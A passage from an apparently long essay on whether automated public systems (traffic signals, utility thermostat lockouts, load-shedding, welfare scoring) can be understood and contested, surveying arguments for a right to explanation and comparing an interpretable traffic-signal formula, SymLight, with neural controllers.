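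The ruling protected his right to speak but did not change the timing of any yellow light. To change that, he had to persuade the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), the professional body whose guidance many cities follow. The Drive's *It Turns Out Yellow Traffic Lights May Not Be Long Enough* recounts how he and three colleagues argued their appeal before a panel of ITE experts. Gizmodo Australia reported that the panel concluded the formula did not fully cover left and right turns. The panel left ITE to decide the timing, and ITE adopted the extended formula in early 2020.

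The fault had been on record for about sixty years. ITE (2023) traces the formula to a 1960 paper that mentioned turning vehicles among its limitations. An ITE handbook adopted the formula five years later to set the minimum length of a yellow light. The traffic consultancy Kittelson adds that the original researchers had not meant to provide national guidance. One of them, the physicist Alexei Maradudin, eventually wrote to ITE to say that engineers could not apply the formula to turning lanes.

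ITE's vote did not bind anyone either. Brenneis (2020), in *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing*, notes that the United States has no federal standard for the length of a yellow light, so each state or city has to decide whether to change its own. This can be slow. California's transportation department, Caltrans (2018), reported that its manual still had no standard for yellow lights in turn-only lanes because a subcommittee had run out of time and postponed the question. Researchers were also still checking the new formula after ITE adopted it. Jerome, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Determining Yellow Change and Clearance Intervals for Left-Turning Phases*, compared the guidance with data from connected vehicles, which transmit their position and speed.

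#### If a network had set the timing

The formula was short and public, so Järlström could reproduce the city's number by hand, find the assumption that failed and propose an extra term to correct it. Any engineer could check his algebra without having to trust him. The same correction works at every junction where a city used the old formula.

Readability did not make the process fast or fair. He needed free lawyers, colleagues with standing in the profession and years of spare time, and most people who get a camera ticket have none of these.

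Yellow lights will probably stay under hand-written rules even where a neural network chooses the greens, as the safety timings did in Kwesiga and colleagues' simulation. But suppose a city let a network set the yellow for each lane and hour of the day. Nobody could find a missing term in it, because the network would contain no terms of that kind. A critic would need other evidence:

- Records of how often drivers enter on red, separated into those who turn and those who go straight. Caltrans used violation and citation data from red-light cameras in a similar way, to review what happened after cities adjusted their yellows.
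- A copy of the controller that outsiders can test, for example with a car 140 feet away that slows to 22 feet per second.
- A published list of cases that the controller must handle correctly, which the city runs again after every retraining.

Together these could show that turning drivers get too little time, but not why, and repairing one city's network would not fix another's. A learned controller does have an advantage over the engineers' formula, which left out turning cars for over half a century. If the controller's training data had included those cars and its score had penalized late entries, it might have given them longer yellows from the start.

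### Locked thermostats in Colorado

On August 30, 2022, temperatures in Denver reached the 90s and a power plant in Pueblo had an unexpected outage. Xcel Energy, the state's largest electricity company, locked the smart thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado households for several hours (Denver7, *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house and found the thermostat fixed at 78 or 79 degrees Fahrenheit, with a message about an "energy emergency." Some customers said on social media that their homes had reached 88 degrees.

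All of them had joined the AC Rewards program, which paid $100 for signing up and $25 a year after that. In return, Xcel could raise their thermostat settings on hot days. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* puts the Colorado membership at 22,190, out of 1.5 million customers. The program's website told customers they could opt out of these adjustments at any time. It also warned, in a sentence quoted by TheBlaze, that in rare emergencies Xcel might make an adjustment "that cannot be overridden."

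Xcel argued that customers had chosen to take part and that a few uncomfortable hours helped everyone. That is a reasonable defense of the lock itself. If the alternative was to cut somebody's power completely, a house at 79 degrees was the smaller harm. But it is a weaker defense of how Xcel had informed people. The company had never used the lock in the program's six years, so customers had learned from experience that they could always override the thermostat. Talarico said he had no idea that it could lock. According to Denver7, a woman in Greeley thought her air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a repair visit, but the technician found nothing wrong.

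#### What Xcel knew about notice

Xcel had evidence of the problem before the lockout. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (April 2022) includes an evaluation of the program's 2020 season by the consultancy Guidehouse. Most new members expected advance warning through the thermostat's app or by email. Xcel gave it only through the app, and few members remembered seeing it. People usually found out about an adjustment from the thermostat itself or because the house got warmer. Guidehouse advised the company to explain when and why it adjusted thermostats, and to consider email or text warnings and a limit on how warm a home could get. Xcel promised better communication that year.

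The same evaluation suggests why a company might hesitate to give better notice. On average, 20 percent of the customers surveyed after an adjustment said they had opted out, compared with 44 percent of those who knew about the adjustment. People who felt hot were more likely to notice, so telling everyone would probably not raise the opt-out rate to 44 percent, but it would still reduce the savings Xcel pays for.

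Guidehouse also surveyed 83 customers on a day when Xcel had not adjusted any thermostats, and nearly half of them reported a change in comfort. Complaints alone are therefore a poor measure of the harm an adjustment did. Smart thermostats measure indoor temperature, so Xcel could report how hot the homes became.

Xcel Energy had written clearer terms for Minnesota, where it would make an adjustment mandatory only after the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, declared a specific level of alert. An outsider can check whether such an alert was in force much more easily than whether a condition like "system emergencies" was met. Xcel also promised to notify customers by email.

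Regulators do not always press for more customer control. When Xcel Energy proposed the program in South Dakota, the state's regulator asked why customers should get a rebate if they could opt out. Xcel answered that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option, or remove those customers from the program. The question was fair, because other customers help pay for the credits, but it also shows that a regulator acting for all customers may side against the few whose homes get hot.

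#### What changed afterwards

The Colorado commission had an opportunity to set rules a few months later. In December 2022, Xcel's Colorado company settled with a dozen or so other parties over its energy-saving programs for the following year. The other parties included the commission's own staff, the state's consumer advocate and the cities of Denver and Boulder. Although residents had these expert representatives, the demand-response section of the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Comprehensive Settlement Agreement* (2022) calls for new programs and more outreach but does not mention lockouts. The problem may have seemed minor beside a demand-response budget of $24.6 million.

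The marketing has, if anything, become more reassuring. By 2024, a Google page for Xcel customers with Nest thermostats said they would "always remain in control", although it also said Xcel might call critical events at any hour. In August 2026, Xcel Energy's enrollment page promised that members could "opt out of any event, any time." That same month, The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) reported on a woman whose thermostat would not let her opt out. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) identifies the program as AC Rewards and the limit as 79 degrees.

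A rule set in advance could have helped all of these customers, whereas an individual appeal would have been heard too late, after the afternoon was over. Such a rule might specify which alert permits a lock, how long the lock can last, how warm a home may get and which households are exempt. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission already regulates comparable powers. In 2023, it rewrote its rules on disconnecting customers, including definitions for advanced meters and for emergencies.

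### Who loses power first

When saving energy is not enough, the grid operator cuts off whole neighborhoods. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas disabled power stations and gas supplies as demand for heating soared. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered local companies to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. According to the joint inquiry by FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

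The companies had planned to rotate short power cuts among neighborhoods, with a sensible rule that spared circuits serving hospitals and other essential sites. They had to shed so much power that too few other circuits were left to rotate, so the same homes stayed dark while homes on a hospital's circuit kept their heating. In Austin, nearly empty office buildings downtown stayed lit for a similar reason. Many gas facilities had never registered as essential sites, so the companies cut their power too, which reduced the fuel reaching the power stations.

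*Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) used nighttime satellite images to identify which places lost power. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as mostly white areas. The images cannot show whether a company cut off a neighborhood or a line there failed, so they do not prove that the companies' lists caused the whole gap. The gap could also have arisen without anyone intending it, because a rule that protects hospitals from outages also protects the people who live near them.

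Before the storm, somebody could have mapped who lived on the protected circuits. At a hearing in a quiet month, residents could have asked why one district was on the list and another was not, and whether the gas companies had registered. To begin challenging the list, they would need only the share of homes in each neighborhood that are on protected circuits, not the location of every critical cable.

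South Africa, which had frequent power cuts for years, made their order much easier to follow. Its national electricity company, Eskom, announced cuts in numbered stages, each adding about 1,000 megawatts. Residents could look up the hours when their area would lose power at each stage, so they could plan their cooking and work and tell when their area was getting more than its share of cuts. But the schedules did not make the policy fair to everyone. In May 2023, after political parties, unions and others sued, a court ordered the government to take steps to spare public hospitals, schools and police stations, and the government appealed.

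Operators can also keep the order as it is and help people cope with it. Xcel shuts off some lines in Colorado when wildfire risk is high, which is dangerous for people who rely on electrical medical equipment. CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* describes a rebate of up to $10,000 toward a home battery for customers enrolled in Xcel's medical program. The rebate at first covered only whole-home batteries, which are of little use to most renters, but it was due to cover portable ones by August 2026. A battery protects the person sooner than disputing the order would, but it doesn't help neighbors who haven't enrolled.

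### What civil servants expect from complaints

Most of these cases depended on unusual persistence or on an existing institution. Amsterdam uses camera cars to enforce parking rules, and these prompted a team of designers to imagine a city service with routine ways to object. Software reads the license plates, and a human inspector looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine. The driver can then see the photographs on a website and appeal within six weeks, so drivers already have a workable way to contest individual decisions.

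In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) made a two-minute video about a different use of camera cars, looking for trash so that software can decide where to send garbage trucks. The system sets how a service runs for everyone rather than fining individuals. In the video, residents feel watched, the software mistakes someone's belongings for trash, and trash piles up because the model is outdated. Residents read an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and decide with the city what to do. The city marks the cars with their purpose, discards personal data before sending the images on, has a person check each image and retrains the model regularly.

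The researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed each for about half an hour or more. Most liked the idea but had serious doubts about whether it would work.

#### The people who complain most

Their most important objection was that residents of affluent neighborhoods report stray trash more often than residents of poorer ones, and get better service as a result. The city had started its real trash-detection pilot partly to correct this, by sending cars to look everywhere. Adjusting the software in response to complaints could bring the inequality back. Several civil servants had seen a similar imbalance in public consultations, where a few confident people did most of the talking.

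A city can treat each complaint as a reason to measure rather than as a vote. If 40 people on one street and two on another say the trucks have stopped coming, staff can check both streets and act on what they find. The number of people who agreed with Järlström had no bearing on whether his formula was right. Measurement can't settle questions of priority, such as how much a bus passenger's time is worth. For those, the city needs an elected council or a paid panel chosen to be representative.

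#### Software that outlasts the policy

Other objections concerned the city itself. Staff who answer the central phone line may not know which software caused a problem. Elected officials often do not understand the systems well enough to debate them, and the developers who do are not accountable to anyone outside their organization. Contracts for purchased systems typically run for three years, and the city may have to wait for the next one to demand more transparency. The city also had no way to use residents' corrections to retrain systems that learn from data.

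The civil servants also pointed out that a new council can change a policy without anyone updating the software that carries it out, so residents who win a policy change could still live under the old setting. This is easier to fix than most of the problems they raised, since the city could require a review of the relevant settings after every election.

Several people worried about the likely burden on staff. One compared it to that of freedom-of-information requests, where the responsible staff were two years behind. Another felt that an advisory council that had opposed AI screening of benefit applications had not fully understood the system's design. This appears to be the Participation Council, whose main objection to Smart Check did not depend on the design. Officials who treat every objection as a misunderstanding will miss objections like this one.

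Alfrink and colleagues conclude that the city concentrates on individual appeals and on consulting residents while it develops a system. They recommend giving residents a say when the city makes the policy, and reporting patterns in appeals to both developers and politicians. One civil servant said that after ten complaints about the same thing, someone should look into it. However, more than half of the interviewees worked in innovation and mostly knew pilot projects, and the researchers did not interview residents. The study records what officials think would go wrong with the service in the video, which nobody has yet run.

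### Whether anyone reads the register

Amsterdam's main response to demands for openness is its public algorithm register, which describes each listed system in plain language. There is little data on how many residents read such registers or object to something because of what they read, so it is unclear whether residents use them.

Indirect evidence suggests that few residents look up systems in the register. To do so, they must first suspect that software was involved, and the civil servants said that people often don't know this. They described residents phoning the city or emailing the developers, and described the register as one more thing for busy project leaders to fill in. The Participation Council learned about Smart Check from city employees, not from the register, and the drivers at the mock charge point did not think to use their receipts to complain. Alfrink and colleagues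 also cite a city survey in which few Amsterdam residents believed they had any real influence, and people who expect to be ignored have little reason to consult a register.

A register can still be worth keeping if journalists, advisers and council members read it for everyone else. They need more than a general description like Smart Check's, which left out the threshold. An entry for a traffic system would be much more useful if it stated how much weight the system gives a bus passenger, the average wait on each street and when the council will next review the setting.

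The city could cheaply check whether residents use the register by publishing the number of visits to each entry and asking everyone who files an objection how they learned that software was involved.

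## Whether people are owed understanding even when the system works

Suppose Dana's agency replaces its faulty scoring program with a system that always pays every claimant exactly what the law provides, on the day it is due. Outside testers have checked a large sample of payments every year for a decade and found no errors. But nobody, including the agency's own staff, can find out how the system calculates the amounts. In March, the system correctly reduces Dana's housing support by 80 a month, and no one can tell her why.

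Many people would say that Dana still has a complaint, though a much smaller one than the victims of Robodebt had. She doesn't know whether taking an extra shift would cost her another 80, or whether she would want to vote against the rule that cut her payment. If either of these matters, catching errors can't be the only reason to make the system understandable, because the system made no error in her case.

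### Planning a life around the rules

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever naming the charge. K. cannot prove his innocence, and he could not have avoided arrest by behaving differently, since he never knew the rules. Vredenburgh sees a milder version of this in Washington, D.C., which began using a proprietary model in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. The teachers could not find anyone to explain their scores.

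The argument has five premises:

1. People have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them, and hold officials to account for mistakes and unfairness.
2. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid.
3. Opaque decisions threaten it.
4. Explanations protect it better than any alternative.
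5. Institutions can provide them at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

If all five hold, people have a right to an explanation. The argument covers human bureaucracies as well as software.

Vredenburgh supports the fourth premise with the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after personality tests. Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red." His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not know how to interpret a red score, so they need the employer to explain why it thought the test was relevant.

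The fifth premise depends on the duty being fairly modest. Institutions would owe people a general description of the rules, the reasons for them, and free experts to help apply them, but not a detailed account of every case. The duty also varies with the stakes, and there is no right where little is at stake. Where a system imposes serious harms or distributes entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out any opaque method that leaves people unable to learn how to comply. Dana's new system fails this test, but a single signal timing is probably too minor for it to apply.

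A defender of the system could offer Dana a calculator that shows the exact payment she would get if she worked an extra shift, so she could plan without any explanation. This would meet much of her practical need. But she would have to think of the right question first, and she may never think to ask whether a letter from her landlord matters.

Pamuk raises a further worry about such answers in *Beyond Transparency*. Child protection agencies already use software to estimate the risk to a child at home. If such a system told parents what to change in order to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The advice would give them the power to get what they want, but it would also give the state power over how they live. Pamuk calls this "empowering subjection," a term from the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, and insists that it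 is still subjection.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) accept that self-advocacy matters but deny that it can support a general right to explanation. They argue that a useful explanation must be true to how the decision was made and open to independent checking. In some decisions, such as choosing the most promising job candidate, the decision-maker has to discover what matters along the way, and they think requiring such explanations would make the choices worse. They argue that when people are owed a full explanation, it is on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. Their objection has little force against benefit rules, which legislators fix in advance, but it applies better to fraud scores, which are meant to discover patterns that nobody has written down.

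### Rule by systems nobody can follow

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* is about whole systems of government. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. Danaher adapts the philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if such people would make better decisions, their rule is legitimate only if they can justify it in terms everyone else can understand.

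Danaher argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens its legitimacy by reducing their ability to do both. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software stores each item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. Danaher thinks that when a system has coercive power over citizens, they must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions as well as know its purpose.

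Someone who judges institutions purely by results would reject the first premise. Danaher replies that such a person might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. He concedes that a defender of this view could count the witness's suffering as one of the results. But the defender would then have to count Dana's bafflement as well.

The second premise is true of only some systems. A published points table is easier to follow than a caseworker's private judgment, so automation can make decisions easier to understand. Danaher thinks secrecy laws, machine learning and the practice of building new programs on top of older ones are making systems more opaque.

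His conclusion is also milder than his title. He does not want to dismantle these systems, which can help electricity grids use more renewable power and tax agencies catch evasion. Instead, he weighs the loss of comprehension against such gains. In Dana's case the gains are as large as they could be, so Danaher's approach might favor keeping the system.

### Power that the public can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, sees the problem as one of power:

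1. Software lets a few people exercise more power over many others.
2. Using power well is not enough. Those who hold it must also follow proper limits and procedures, and must have the public's authorization.
3. The public must be able to determine whether they are meeting these conditions.
4. When opaque software is involved, it can do so only if those in power can explain their decisions.

For the third premise, Lazar imagines a state that treats everyone equally and stays within its powers, but whose citizens have no way to find this out. He argues that citizens who can't tell whether the state treats them as equals don't have equal standing. Authorization fails too, because agreeing to something unknown is hardly agreement, and people can't withdraw their support from a practice they know nothing about.

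Dana's system is better than this secret state because the law is public, and so are ten years of test results, which give citizens good evidence that the agency pays what it should. Lazar's second example fits her case more closely. A person bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do very well, but they would be more in control of their own life if they made the same choices for reasons they understood. Lazar thinks a community that relies on a process it cannot understand is likewise less self-determining. This seems right, but it is a weaker charge than illegitimacy, and he accepts that an extremely valuable goal can sometimes outweigh these concerns.

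Lazar, unlike Vredenburgh, argues that the explanation is owed mainly to the political community, and that officials can often provide it by explaining how the whole system works. The driver who loses 12 seconds at a junction has too little at stake for a personal right to an explanation, but as a citizen she can still ask how the city sets its signals.

Traffic signals also show a limit of the thought experiment. A benefit payment can be correct because legislators have already decided who should get what, but a green light has no correct length until someone decides how much a pedestrian's time is worth compared with a driver's. Pamuk would therefore have officials justify a system's purpose, the measure it optimizes and how it distributes benefits and burdens. They can do this in ordinary language even if nobody can follow the model's calculations.

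### Rules that nobody voted for

The law professor Danielle Citron made a legal version of the argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008), much of which concerned error. In Colorado, for example, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

Citron's other complaint applies even when the system makes no mistakes. American agencies normally have to announce a new rule and invite comments before adopting it. A programmer who turns a vague policy into exact code also makes rules, but without announcing them. Even if the programmer chooses wisely, the people entitled to comment have no chance to do so.

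Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail of the rules it applied in each case. She wanted hearing officers to learn about people's tendency to trust computers and to explain any reliance on them. She also wanted agencies to let outsiders test the code and to avoid automating policies that call for discretion. Some of these safeguards would be pointless in a system that never erred, but Dana would still want the audit trail because it would show whether the rule that cost her 80 came from the legislature or from a contractor.

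### Whether a fair process makes bad news easier to accept

Psychologists have tested how much people care about process apart from the result. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), some students gave their views on a work target before the experimenter set it, some only after it was final, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer change the target, still rated the process fairer than those who never spoke.

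Explanations can also affect behavior. Jerald Greenberg (1990) studied a manufacturer that cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, managers explained the reasons fully and with evident regret, while at the other they said very little. Theft rose at both plants, but much more at the second. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 sets of data and found that fair procedures matter most to people when the outcome is bad.

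The evidence is weaker outside the laboratory. Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed research on policing and found that people who think the police treat them fairly are more likely to obey the law, but few studies show that fairer treatment causes this. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the result made some people think it fairer and others less fair, because it revealed who had done better. Letting the group adjust the division improved perceived fairness more reliably.

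This research counts against the view that people care only about results, but it doesn't prove that they are owed an explanation. The students who spoke too late to affect the outcome were still content with having a say, so an operator could use the same research to design a consultation that changes nothing. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites the legal philosophers Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that defendants should get a hearing even when the court would reach the right verdict without one.

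### Human officials are opaque too

Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics of algorithms apply a double standard. People often do not know why they decided as they did. A caseworker may sincerely say she denied a claim because a document was missing, when in fact the claimant's accent swayed her. If society accepts her account, it seems unreasonable to demand an explanation of a neural network's inner workings.

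Lazar answers that institutions can show, without reading an official's mind, which procedure she followed, what evidence she used, whether she had the authority to decide, and whether she treated similar cases alike. Operators can provide the same information about software. Buijsman adds that even an imperfect human explanation is useful, because other people can judge whether the stated reasons are good. If the caseworker cites a missing document, Dana can produce it.

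The objection therefore works against a demand for a complete account of a model's calculations, which no one asks of a human brain, but not against a demand for reasons and records. There is also some justification for being stricter with software, because one setting can affect every claimant in the country, while a biased caseworker affects the people she sees.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that advocates of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of policy. They think such a right would in most cases be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or worse than other ways of protecting people. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. That may be true across the whole economy, but such cases are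 probably more common in welfare, where the decision often depends on a fact that only the claimant knows.

### Trusting aircraft and medicines

Passengers board aircraft without understanding how they fly, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should likewise prefer an accurate opaque system to a less accurate one that doctors can explain, because wrong diagnoses harm patients. *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

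Lazar accepts much of this for medicine, but gives three reasons why it does not carry over easily to public power. In medicine, researchers can test a drug in randomized trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Public systems meet these conditions to different degrees. A city can measure whether a new signal controller shortens delays, and nearly everyone wants shorter delays, although drivers on the main road and the side street may disagree about whose wait to shorten. A fraud score is much harder to test, since the agency learns the truth only about people it investigates. The agency's interests can also conflict with the claimant's. A utility can test its demand forecast, but no trial can determine which neighborhood should lose power first.

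Buijsman also argues that an accurate system doesn't always lead to accurate decisions, because a person often makes the final choice. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 percent of the time alone and 53.9 percent with help from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they usually kept their own answer. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with the more accurate AI did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

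Explanations do not reliably fix this. Buijsman reports that standard explanations, such as lists of important factors, made little or no difference in several studies, though a few designed for a particular task did help. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, its outcomes are a reason to use it. The comparison with aircraft is therefore reasonable for some technical tasks, such as forecasting load on a cable, but weak wherever the operator and the resident want different things.

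### People who would rather not know

Drivers at the mock charge point in the Netherlands mostly wanted to charge their cars and leave. If residents are indifferent, a duty to explain may seem to burden operators without benefiting anyone.

But a right to explanation can be valuable even to people who seldom use it. Few people attend court hearings, yet most would object if judges closed them to the public. Lazar asks only that operators be able to explain their decisions when asked. Vredenburgh thinks people have good reason to spend their time on other things, so her proposal includes free access to experts. Indifference is a good reason not to force explanations on people when they plug in a car. It doesn't justify having no explanation available, because a driver who doesn't care about a slow charge today may care a great deal about a power cut in January.

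### Leaving it to auditors and elected bodies

If most residents will never read an explanation, perhaps someone else can read it for them. Lazar partly agrees. He thinks that when publishing details would do harm, it can be enough to explain a system privately to the public's representatives, as armed forces do.

Danaher doubts that this solves the problem, because ordinary citizens and judges would have to believe whatever the experts told them, and rule by experts would replace rule by algorithm. Pamuk points out that the experts often come from the companies that sell the software. These experts choose what to reveal and decide what counts as bias or fairness, which is a political judgment. The public then has to find a way to hold them to account.

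These are good reasons to be careful about how governments appoint auditors, but not to do without them. People already depend on lawyers, accountants and doctors, which is tolerable when they can get a second opinion and the expert doesn't work for the other side. A publicly funded adviser whom Dana can choose meets that standard better than a consultant the agency hires. Auditors can also check technical claims, such as whether a model wrongly flags one group more often, while elected bodies decide how large a difference is acceptable. Voters need to know the system's goals and results to hold those bodies to account, but they don't need to know its weights.

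### When institutions no longer need people to understand them

The arguments so far assume that somebody could change Dana's system if the public wanted to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether this would last. The paper suggests that governments and economies have served people reasonably well partly because neither could run without people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, even if elections continue.

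People can lose influence over institutions without any machine seizing power. Each agency or company automates to save money or keep up with rivals, and each step may be sensible by itself. The changes also reinforce one another, since wealth from automated businesses can shape politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

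Understanding matters in this account because people who run a system can also obstruct it. Robodebt's whistleblower and the tribunal members who ruled against averaging understood how the scheme worked. They did not stop it, but they left a record that later helped to expose it. An agency whose staff cannot follow its decisions would have fewer such people, and might have nobody who could notice if its system slowly departed from what the public wanted.

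Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the danger seems unlikely if developers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their users intend, at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI advisers what was happening and have them defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Even if a person's adviser is loyal, competition can still reward institutions that ignore people's wishes.

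Another reason for doubt is that governments already support many people whose labor they do not need, including pensioners, although pensioners can vote and most have relatives who work. Norway is also a well-known exception to the comparison with oil, because it remained a responsive democracy after oil made it rich. It had strong democratic institutions before the money arrived, which suggests that the danger is avoidable and that it is better to establish public control early. For now the argument rests mainly on analogy, because no country has automated its government nearly this much.

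In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about the related question of whether people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, an idea with supporters inside Anthropic (Mills, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control," according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

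Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei.

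All of these companies sell AI that takes over work from people, so their leaders have commercial reasons to sound reassuring. At least in public, they all reject the idea of AI governing people. Amodei's position is stricter than Lazar's, which allows for exceptions. But it remains unsettled where governing begins. Castro notes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate whether machines should govern people from how much work they should do unaided. For example, a city that installs a traffic light controller can hand over both the choice of which lane gets the next green light, which looks like ordinary work, and the decision to count a full bus the same as a single car, which is a judgment about whose time matters.

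## What legibility costs in efficiency

The case for letting an opaque system run a public service assumes that it does the job better than anything people could understand. The price of legibility measures how much better. It is the performance an operator loses by using the best legible system instead of the best available one, as a share of the latter's performance. For travel time, where less is better, the formula is

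$$P=\frac{T_{\text{legible}}-T_{\text{best}}}{T_{\text{best}}}$$

If the best traffic controller of any kind gets drivers through a network in 100 seconds on average, and the best one that residents can follow takes 104, legibility adds 4 percent to travel time. This figure can't be negative, because legible controllers are included among those "of any kind". Comparing the best legible controller with the best opaque one instead can give a negative figure, which is the time a city would lose by choosing the opaque controller.

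The loss of efficiency also depends on how simple people require a model to be. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes this tradeoff as a curve showing the best performance achievable at each level of simplicity. Performance can fall suddenly as the required simplicity increases. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), training that moderately favored simplicity produced a short maintenance rule whose decisions cost about as much over a bridge's life as a neural network's. When training favored simplicity ten times as strongly, performance fell drastically.

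Besides the model itself, an operator has to pay for notices, staff who can answer questions and people to hear appeals. These costs do not depend on how simple the model is, since a city can offer or refuse hearings whether it uses a neural network or a one-line rule. Robodebt, for example, used a very simple calculation, and the government saved money by cutting back on checking. Appeals may be slow and expensive, but that is not a reason to reject interpretable models.

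### Building a formula symbol by symbol

SymLight, which Liao and colleagues published in November 2025, searches for a short formula that gives every traffic movement a priority. Every 20 seconds, the controller adds up the priorities of the movements in each phase and gives the green light to the phase with the highest total.

The formula can use eight measurements, four for the lane leading into the junction and the same four for the lane leading out: how many cars are waiting, how many cars there are in all, how many are close enough to get through on one green, and how full the lane is. It can combine them by adding, multiplying, dividing, changing the sign or taking the larger or smaller of two values, with a limit of about six operations. That still leaves far too many formulas to try them all. SymLight uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo,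 which works like this:

1. The program starts with an empty formula and adds one symbol at a time. At each step it picks the symbol $\tau$ with the highest value of

$$Q(\pi,\tau)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\pi)}{N(\pi,\tau)}}$$

   where $\pi$ is the formula so far, $Q$ is the best score that adding $\tau$ has ever led to, $N(\pi)$ counts the visits to this partial formula and $N(\pi,\tau)$ counts how often the program then chose $\tau$. The second term is large for symbols it has neglected, so it keeps exploring.
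2. On reaching a partial formula with a continuation it has never tried, it adds one of these new symbols at random.
3. It fills in the rest partly by chance, favoring pairs of symbols that occur together in the ten best formulas found so far.
4. It runs the finished formula in a traffic simulator. The shorter the average travel time, the higher the score.
5. It passes the score back to every step that led to the formula, and starts again.

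For one junction in Hangzhou, the search arrived at

$$\text{priority}=LI\times DI^2$$

$LI$ is the number of cars on the incoming lane divided by the combined capacity of the incoming and outgoing lanes. $DI$ is the share of the junction's cars that are on that lane and near enough to get through on one green. Suppose the main road has an $LI$ of 0.3 and a $DI$ of 0.2, and the side street has an $LI$ of 0.2 and a $DI$ of 0.3. The main road scores 0.3 × 0.2², or 0.012, and the side street scores 0.2 × 0.3², or 0.018. The side street gets the green, although its lane is emptier, because it has more cars near enough to get through.

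A driver can check this by hand, and can also see that the formula leaves out how long anyone has waited. A side street with one waiting car might have an $LI$ of 0.02 and a $DI$ of 0.05, for a priority of 0.00005. If the main road has an $LI$ of 0.2 and a $DI$ of 0.5, its priority is a thousand times higher, and the lone driver could wait until the main road nearly empties. One long wait hardly changes the average travel time, so the search does little to prevent one. A resident who reads the formula can ask the city to add a maximum wait.

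### The price in traffic

Liao and colleagues compared SymLight with several other controllers, including MPLight, a neural controller from 2020; TinyLight, a smaller neural network designed for cheap hardware; and MaxPressure, a rule that traffic researchers wrote by hand. The table gives average travel times in seconds and the efficiency lost to legibility, calculated from those times.

| | Hangzhou, first junction | Hangzhou, second junction | Los Angeles, four junctions |
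|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 121.2 | 138.7 | 588.2 |
| MPLight | 119.6 | 122.6 | 578.0 |
| TinyLight | 102.9 | 121.0 | 489.9 |
| SymLight | 90.1 | 118.8 | 410.3 |
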